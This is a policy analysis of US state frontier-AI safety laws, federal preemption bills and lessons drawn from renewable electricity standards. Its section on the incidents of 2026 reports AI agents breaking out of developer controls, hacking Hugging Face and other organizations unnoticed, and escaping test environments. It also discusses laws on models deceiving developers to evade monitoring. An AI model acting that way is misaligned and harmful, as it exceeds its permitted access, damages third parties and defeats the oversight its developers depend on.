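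It is harder to say whether the change in coverage made the law stricter. Dropping the $100 million cost test extends the law to models that cost less to train. But the law no longer covers smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Measuring company size by revenue also exempts a well-funded startup from the heaviest duties if it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing before it sells much.

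New York copied parts of California's law but made others stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can be three times as high. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and help pay for it. That office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a power that California's law does not give its agency. New York's utility regulators used similar authority to set the state's first three renewable targets without a vote in the legislature.

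The best explanation for the amendments is that New York wanted its law to match California's. It copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, along with the definition of catastrophic risk and the contents of the framework. A company that already complies with SB 53 can use most of the same documents in New York. New York's original law was stricter than California's. If the state had been trying to outdo California, it would have kept the audits and the larger fines, but it gave up much of the stricter law before any company had to comply.

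### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. The act uses California's thresholds and generally follows the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does.

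The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It checks whether the developer has complied with the act and has internal controls good enough to keep it compliant. Its report must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a redacted copy.

Illinois requires a developer to follow its own framework, so an audit can catch a company that skips a test it promised, but not necessarily one that promised too little. For example, a framework could commit the company to testing a model for biological risks before release but set the danger threshold too high. The company could then run the test, release a dangerous model and still pass the audit. The original New York law would at least have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable.

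| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Size threshold | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
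| Annual third-party audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from 2028 |

On most of these measures, each new law has been at least as strict as SB 53, partly because SB 53 set a low starting point. Only the Illinois audit restores a requirement that legislators had passed in SB 1047 or New York's original act.

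A known gap in California's law seems to explain Illinois's audit requirement better than any particular incident does. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had included an audit requirement, as had the act that Hochul signed and then cut back. Illinois drafters could see that California's law lacked one and how another state had worded it. Illinois also gave developers almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law before the requirement begins.

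### California licenses auditors that nobody has to hire

California was already working on audits separately. In June 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reported on two bills to set standards for independent assessments of AI. Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by September 15, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

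SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" with enough expertise to assess models for safety. Using one is voluntary, but companies have some reason to do so. Moses explains that if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can treat the assessment as relevant evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof that the company was careful.

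AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a compulsory register for AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an auditor needs the client's written permission to disclose confidential information, except in cases such as a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry.

Neither California law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois did roughly the reverse, requiring audits but setting only general standards for auditors. The two approaches could support each other, because companies preparing for their first Illinois audit will need qualified auditors. The California laws also make a future audit requirement easier to adopt, since legislators could no longer object that there was no way to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones.

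Newsom then sped up both laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, confirms the May 2027 deadline for publishing the certification criteria. It also sets a December 2027 deadline that appears to concern the auditor register, which Moses says was due to start in 2029. More importantly, the order gave the Government Operations Agency two months to study four ways of strengthening the state's AI safety laws:

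- placing outside auditors inside the offices of every large frontier developer
- having outside experts verify the companies' frameworks and risk reports
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of incidents that companies must report

### The incidents of 2026

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He justified it by citing a series of incidents. According to the order, people had apparently tried to use AI products to create biological weapons, and AI agents had broken through their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed.

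In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing agents when they hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) mentions other attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports dozens of cases in which models escaped a test environment and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

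SB 53 was in force throughout, but it may not have required companies to report these incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

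The law's definitions support this argument. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into another company's computers usually injures nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other clause that might apply covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company that an attack like the one on Hugging Face met none of these definitions. The New York and Illinois laws may have the same gap because they borrow so much from California's.

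The gap existed from the start, but only real incidents showed how much it mattered. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit both apply only when a company has a duty to report.

The agency delivered its advice in November, drawing on experts including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. It recommended that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Johnson said this power would apply if a company refused to contain a model itself.

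The agency also wanted authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. No earlier California law had addressed this. It had become a practical concern because companies were using AI for more and more of their research.

### AB 1: a stricter version of SB 53

Bauer-Kahan's proposed Assembly Bill (AB) 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 along these lines. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would extend the rules to more companies and more of the model development process.

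The computation threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentator's reading of the bill text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. AB 1 would cover this model, which is well below the current threshold. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so a company that sells in Europe may already have had to do this calculation.

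AB 1 would also change the definition of large developers to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would close the exemption for well-funded companies with little revenue. New York's original act used a similar measure, based on computing costs, before legislators replaced it with California's revenue test.

Companies would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one hour instead of 24 if lives were at immediate risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover losses of control like those that occurred in the summer. This matters more than the shorter deadlines because it would settle whether companies have to report such incidents at all.

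Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a check only before release would have come too late.

The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, who has some reason to be lenient because they may want to be hired again the next year. An annual audit also covers what the company has already done, whereas an on-site evaluator could object before a decision is final. But evaluators who spend all their time in one company can adopt its point of view, even if the state assigns them.

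The bill would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one, which SB 53 does not. Mowshowitz also reports that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

The November recommendations called for minimum standards for all AI developers, but the bill, AB 1, applies only to companies that train frontier models, and its heaviest requirements apply only to the large companies among them.

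Timing could be a problem even if the bill passes easily. Moses notes that a new California law usually takes effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make it take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote or by putting it in a budget bill.

### SB 27: limits on the pace of development

The other major bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go beyond the existing laws by regulating how fast companies develop more powerful models. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would report each month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Outside evaluators would check the figures.

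According to Mowshowitz, the bill would cap the share of computing power a company uses for AI research and development and set a minimum for spending on safety and security. It would also make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits over time and might impose absolute limits on how fast capabilities advance.

A cap on the share of a company's chips used for research would not necessarily slow that research down. Under a 40 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 40,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000, it could use 80,000 and still comply. Companies could also dispute what counts as research, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Absolute limits would avoid the first problem, but the state would have to choose a safe speed, and regulators have very little experience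 to base that on.

In support of the bill, Becker argues that AI systems that build their successors could improve faster than people can control them. He told reporters that "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back", according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker and Bonta, believes companies know of basic safety practices but mostly don't follow them because none is willing to fall behind its competitors. If he is right, a rule that binds every large developer at once could help companies adopt practices they hesitate to adopt alone, though it would not bind developers in China or other countries.

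Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the same day. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports proposals to temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. Other bills would make developers liable for harm, and one would make them criminally liable if a model escaped human control.

### Who supports the new bills?

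Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are also sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, as is Bonta. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His promise may matter most, because SB 1047 had the support of most of the legislature but not of the governor.

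Some employees of the companies have praised the bills. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as supporters, and Nanda hopes Google will back the bills. Another OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about the proportional computing caps in SB 27. These are personal views. OpenAI employees also signed letters in favor of SB 1047 while the company lobbied against it.

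Anthropic's chief executive has come closer to endorsing the general approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a week before the bills, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and announced that the company would slow some of its own work. One measure was a trial 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. SB 27 would legally require a similar delay. But supporting the principle does not commit Anthropic to this bill, and companies have often accepted a general aim and then fought over the details.

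Mowshowitz thinks these bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the serious restrictions apply only to frontier developers. He expects critics to repeat the common argument that strict AI rules favor the largest companies, which can afford to comply, but thinks it fits these bills badly. He is largely right about SB 27. His view is less clearly right for AB 1, whose lower computation threshold would bring in smaller developers, although they would be exempt from the most expensive duties.

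A more serious objection is that legislators may still not know enough to write detailed rules, which is why they chose disclosure when they passed SB 53 in 2025. That law had been in force for less than a year when they introduced its replacement, and the first compulsory audits anywhere are more than a year away. Ziosi agrees that California needs better incident reports and a stronger system of evaluation. AB 1 mostly meets those needs, and the experience of 2026 supports it. There is less evidence for any particular cap on computing power. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but admits he would not have a year ago, because he feared the state would implement it badly. He changed his mind because he thinks self-improving AI could arrive in less than a year.

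### Are the states trying to outdo one another?

California's politicians describe the state as a leader. Newsom's order states that no state has taken "more aggressive action" on the safety of technology, and his office calls the state's framework "nation-leading". Johnson notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, which gives him a reason to care whether California is seen as leading. By September 2026 that claim could be challenged, because Illinois required audits and California did not. The first measure Newsom asked his officials to study, stationing auditors inside every large developer, would put California ahead again.

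Other evidence points away from competition between the states, though that sequence resembles it. The order cites the year's incidents and the lack of federal action, and does not mention Illinois. The Senate Judiciary Committee was considering AB 1405 in 2025, long before Illinois had a frontier AI law. Bauer-Kahan's case for AB 1 rests on what SB 53 failed to cover, and Becker's on the speed of AI development. Newsom urged Congress and the president, rather than other states, to treat California's framework as "a floor, not a ceiling".

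States also gain less from strict AI rules than from strict electricity rules. A higher renewable target can attract a wind developer, but reporting deadlines don't attract AI companies. Irene Liu, who runs an AI program at Stanford Law School, told Focal News that California feels a need to regulate because so many frontier companies are already there.

The states have clearly influenced one another through the text of their laws. New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions within ten months, along with its threshold of $500 million in revenue. So far, this copying has set a common minimum and, in New York, weakened a stricter law to bring it closer to that minimum. If California passes AB 1, its definitions will no longer match those in the other two states, and New York's legislators will have to decide whether to copy California's text again.

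## Federal limits on state electricity and AI rules

Federal law left California free to raise its electricity target repeatedly. Congress never replaced the state standards with a national one, and the courts upheld them. The frontier AI laws are less secure because several proposals in Congress would override (preempt) them and stop states from passing stricter ones.

### Why states could keep raising electricity targets

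The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) exclusive authority over wholesale electricity sales between states, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing, LLC* (2016) explains. States control retail sales and which power plants to build. An RPS applies to retail suppliers, so it falls under state authority. In 2012 FERC decided it had no authority over renewable energy certificates sold separately from power, which left that market to the states too.

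Congress came close to a national standard several times. The Senate approved a 10 percent standard in 2005 and the House approved 15 percent in 2007, but the two chambers never agreed on one bill. The House's 2009 climate bill set a target of 20 percent by 2020, which utilities could meet partly through energy efficiency. It also let states require more, so California could still have required 33 percent if the Senate had passed the bill.

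### The challenge to Colorado's standard

Opponents also challenged renewable electricity requirements in court. Colorado's voters adopted a 10 percent requirement in 2004, and the state later raised it to 30 percent by 2020, according to Foley & Lardner. In 2011 the Energy and Environment Legal Institute, whose members included a fossil fuel producer, sued to overturn the requirement.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause, courts infer from this power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. The Energy & Environment Legal Institute pointed out that Colorado shares a grid with ten other states and parts of Canada and Mexico, according to Justia's *Energy & Environment Legal v. Epel* (2015). Less demand for coal power in Colorado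 therefore hurt coal producers elsewhere. On appeal, the institute argued only that Colorado was controlling conduct outside its borders, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Epel*.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, rejected the argument in July 2015. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court two years later, wrote the opinion. The Supreme Court had used this rule against laws that controlled prices. Colorado instead regulated the quality of the electricity sold there and treated generators in every state alike. It also wasn't clear that the mandate hurt customers in other states. Gorsuch reasoned, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that it might reduce demand for fossil-fuel power and so make it cheaper across the grid.

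Law360's *Think 10th Circ. Endorses State RPS?* (2015) warned against reading the decision as a general endorsement of these standards. The caution was justified because a state that reserves its purchases for local plants discriminates against those in other states. In a 2013 case about transmission costs, another appeals court remarked that Michigan could not constitutionally refuse to count renewable power from other states. Raising the percentage is legally safer for states than trying to keep the investment within their borders.

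### Where federal authority over electricity begins

*Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) shows how a state can overstep its authority. To get a gas plant built, Maryland made its utilities guarantee the developer, CPV, a price for 20 years. The guarantee covered capacity, which is a plant's commitment to be available when the grid needs it. PJM, the regional grid operator, buys capacity through an auction that FERC oversees.

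Suppose the guaranteed price was $300 a day per megawatt. If the auction price was $200, the utilities paid CPV the $100 difference. If the auction price was $350, CPV paid them $50. CPV received $300 either way, but only if it sold its capacity in the auction.

The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's program 8 to 0. FERC had approved the auction as the only way to set the price, and Maryland had replaced that price with its own, according to Justia's *Hughes v. Talen Energy Mktg., LLC* (2016). States can still support new plants in other ways, such as tax incentives, direct subsidies and state ownership, provided the support is "untethered to a generator's wholesale market participation", according to Holland & Knight's *Supreme Court Confirms State Limits on Wholesale Power Generation* (2016).

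Renewable energy certificates meet that condition because a wind farm earns them by generating power, whether or not it sells anything in a particular auction. In 2018 two appeals courts relied on the same distinction to uphold payments to nuclear plants in New York and Illinois. The rulings helped protect clean electricity standards as well as renewable ones.

### The 2025 order against state climate laws

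In April 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to identify state climate and energy laws that might be illegal and to act against them. In the order, he criticized New York and Vermont for charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage, and California for its limits on carbon emissions. He did not name any state's renewable electricity standard.

Within a month of the order, the Justice Department had sued four states. It tried to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing oil companies, and it challenged the New York and Vermont laws. None of the suits challenged an RPS. In the year after the order, the only RPS repeal Barbose records was by Arizona's own commission. The administration did more damage by obstructing projects, for example by stopping construction of Empire Wind for a month.

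### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more. Suppose Congress gave AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If that rule were a floor, California could still require a report within 24 hours, and a company that met California's deadline would also meet the federal one. If it were a ceiling, California could not enforce its shorter deadline.

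A federal ceiling can be strict, since Congress could set tough national requirements and still bar states from adding to them. Congress can also exempt some states from a ceiling. In 1967 it took over the regulation of emissions from new cars but allowed California to set stricter limits, and in 1977 it let other states copy California's.

### From a moratorium to a federal standard

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws would not have replaced them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate weakened the ban and then, on July 1, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defense bill.

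On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Trump also used the order to threaten to withhold some broadband grants from states with such laws and to call for legislation setting a national standard. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier AI laws after he signed it.

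The order told the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Opponents of Colorado's renewable electricity target made much the same argument in court and lost, and the argument has since become harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court, in another opinion by Gorsuch, upheld a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. SB 53 likewise applies to companies wherever they are based.

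Free speech may be a stronger ground for challenging frontier AI laws, and it is one that electricity standards never faced. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. Frontier AI laws also compel companies to publish statements about their own practices, but a court might well treat them differently because they deal with technical risks rather than controversial opinions.

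In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation that would stop states from regulating AI development but preserve their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The detailed bills came from Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that existing laws in states such as Illinois would survive, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on enforcement.

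Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". In July the sponsors revised the draft's frontier AI provisions and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill had a narrower preemption clause, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

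*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) borrows heavily from state laws, using their threshold of 10^26 operations and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit, as in Illinois.

The bill would also do things that no state law does. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether its precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had kept its promises. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the evaluator a lot of discretion. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on it or stop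 its use for 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods.

Penalties for breaking the transparency and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and help enforce the rules.

In return, states would be barred from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state might still argue that "new" covers only obligations created after the federal law, which would leave the three existing laws in force. The summary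 and the ban on enforcement are both evidence against that reading.

If the bill became law, it would block most of AB 1, the proposed replacement for SB 53, including the faster incident reports and the state evaluators inside companies. It less clearly covers SB 27's cap on computing power for AI research, because a cap is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would probably argue that the cap interferes with the federal scheme. California could reply that Congress listed the subjects it wanted to take over and did not include limits on computing power.

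The federal rules would also be easier to loosen than to tighten. The official in charge could exempt more companies by raising the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, without a new law. The bill's summary mentions no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, California could not extend its disclosure and audit rules to models above 10^25 operations, as AB 1 would, so Congress would have to act.

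### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

Under the draft summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would register with the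 Commerce Department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to hold a license.

The draft would also have preempted some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A clause limited to duplicate reporting rules would leave AB 1's other provisions in force, but one covering all frontier safety rules would not.

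Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this and replies that when a company circulates a bill, it is in practice asking for what the bill contains. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears it could forestall stronger regulation.

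Anthropic had always been willing to accept preemption in exchange for a rigorous law, so the draft does not strictly contradict the June statement. The critics object that the draft was not rigorous enough to justify accepting preemption.

### One national rule or several state rules

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government), Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks from AI "don't stop at state lines." A weapon built in Ohio with a model's help can kill people in Florida, and neither state can do much about a developer in San Francisco. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and hackers, and it can issue one order for the whole country. There is also a democratic argument for national rules, because if a company builds every model to satisfy California, California's legislators are making decisions for people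 in other states who cannot vote them out.

The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). This is still a fairly small problem for frontier safety because the three state laws are so similar. It would grow if California passed AB 1 and the other two states kept their current laws.

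The best argument for state authority is that Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law, while three states have. States can also correct one another's omissions, as Illinois did when it required audits. If federal law set a ceiling, any mistake in it would apply everywhere until Congress fixed it, and enforcement would depend mainly on one administration. For example, the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft, which preceded the Act, "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

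A federal floor would address interstate risks while letting states keep experimenting, but companies would still face rules that vary by state, so developers would have less reason to support it. Their support may affect whether any federal law passes.

### Does state tightening invite preemption?

Stricter state laws give companies a reason to ask for a uniform federal law. Car manufacturers dropped their opposition to federal emission standards in the mid-1960s, when California had begun to regulate exhaust and other states were considering doing the same. AI developers are in a similar position because they sell essentially the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can determine how that model works nationwide.

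Electricity suppliers had much less reason to want a single national rule. Most serve one state or a few neighboring ones, and a national standard would have simplified little for a utility that operated only in California. Suppliers could also usually pass the cost of a higher target on to customers. Strict state standards therefore created little pressure for a federal ceiling.

For AI, the timing partly supports the idea. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June 2026 draft appeared within weeks of Illinois's legislature passing SB 315, and the later bill's summary lists the three state laws among its targets. But the House voted for the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, so frontier safety laws could not have prompted that vote. State activity on AI in general may have, since Colorado had already passed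 a broad law on AI discrimination and legislators elsewhere had introduced hundreds of AI bills.

Those laws seem to have changed what supporters of preemption would offer in exchange for it. The 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. A year later Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, was sponsoring audits, large fines and emergency powers. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 cannot alone explain this change, because most of the proposal was public by early June, before the summer's incidents. Obernolte also needed Democratic votes, and Democrats had little reason to give up working state laws for less than those laws already required.

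### What the new Congress may change

In early December 2026 Congress had not preempted the state frontier AI laws. The main proposals differ most in how they treat the states.

| Proposal | Federal requirements | Effect on state laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI rules | Removed by the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Introduced, not enacted |
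| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Draft |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluations, limited power to block models | Overrides some state laws | Company revising it |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Floor | Outline only |

The Senate draft would impose a duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Support for state authority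 therefore extends beyond Democrats, and Trahan's sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act shows that some Democrats will accept a federal ceiling on state rules.

Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), which predicts that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that she has proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks.

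Democratic control makes another bare moratorium very unlikely. It does not guarantee a floor, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Trump wants preemption, and many Democrats want to protect the state laws. The two sides could settle on a strict federal law with a narrow ceiling, or fail to agree. Congress repeatedly failed to pass a national renewable electricity standard, and states kept raising their own.

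## Which causes of tightening are present in AI law

AI laws are likely to tighten the way California's electricity standard did only if conditions similar to those that helped raise electricity targets exist for AI. Comparing six states helps to identify those conditions, because some conditions were present both in states that raised their targets and in states that abandoned them.

| State | Cost of renewable power | Organized beneficiaries | Utilities | Party in control | Near-term requirement | Outcome |
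|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Fell from 2007 | Many by 2011 | Opposed at first, in favor by 2015 | Democratic legislature | Binding interim targets | Raised repeatedly |
| New York | Fell, then rose after 2021 | Few, apart from small solar companies | A state agency does most of the buying | Democratic since 2019 | None before 2030 | Raised three times, far behind schedule |
| Texas | Fell | Large wind industry | Target easy to meet | Republican | Met in 2008 | Raised once, then repealed |
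| Kansas | Fell | Wind developers | Did not lead the repeal campaign | Republican | Already met | Made voluntary |
| Ohio | Fell, but so did gas prices | Few | FirstEnergy opposed | Republican from 2011 | Rising each year | Frozen, then cut |
| Arizona | Fell | Large solar industry | Largest utility opposed a 50 percent target | Republican commission | Already met | Repeal approved, in dispute |

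### What separated increases from reversals

Renewable power became cheaper in all six states, so falling prices cannot explain why California kept raising its target while Arizona's commission voted to repeal its own. Low prices also led developers to build where no law required it. Windy states such as Texas, Oklahoma and Iowa accounted for 62 percent of new wind capacity over the past decade, according to Carbon Brief's *How US renewable energy growth persists despite federal policy uncertainty*. Cheap renewable power makes a higher target affordable, but the companies that once wanted the target can also stop caring about it.

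Industry size does not distinguish the two groups either. Companies fought for a standard when the next increase would bring them contracts, as in California. They had little reason to do so once they could sell more than the law required, as in Texas, Kansas and Arizona. Ohio's target was still rising when the legislature froze it, but few local companies depended on it, and FirstEnergy was losing money on its power plants.

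Utilities did the most damage to standards when they stood to lose business. California's large utilities had less to lose because they had sold most of their fossil-fuel plants and could charge customers for new contracts. Nevada's largest utility stayed neutral in 2018, and voters approved a 50 percent target. In Arizona, the largest utility's parent company paid for a campaign that defeated almost the same measure.

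Republicans controlled the commission or at least one legislative chamber every time a state repealed its target, and also when Ohio froze its target. Democrats also retreated when electricity bills were high, as in New Jersey and Connecticut, but not as far. States raised their targets most reliably where legislators were sympathetic, suppliers could pass on the cost, and companies expected new business from the next law. A big election victory could make up for a lack of experience, as it did in Virginia.

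A policy's design may also help it tighten. In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) compared the European Union's carbon market with its renewable energy directive and found that an early version of a policy can make it easier to adopt a stricter one later. They list several design choices that may help, including cost controls, compensation for reluctant participants and ways for governments to learn from experience.

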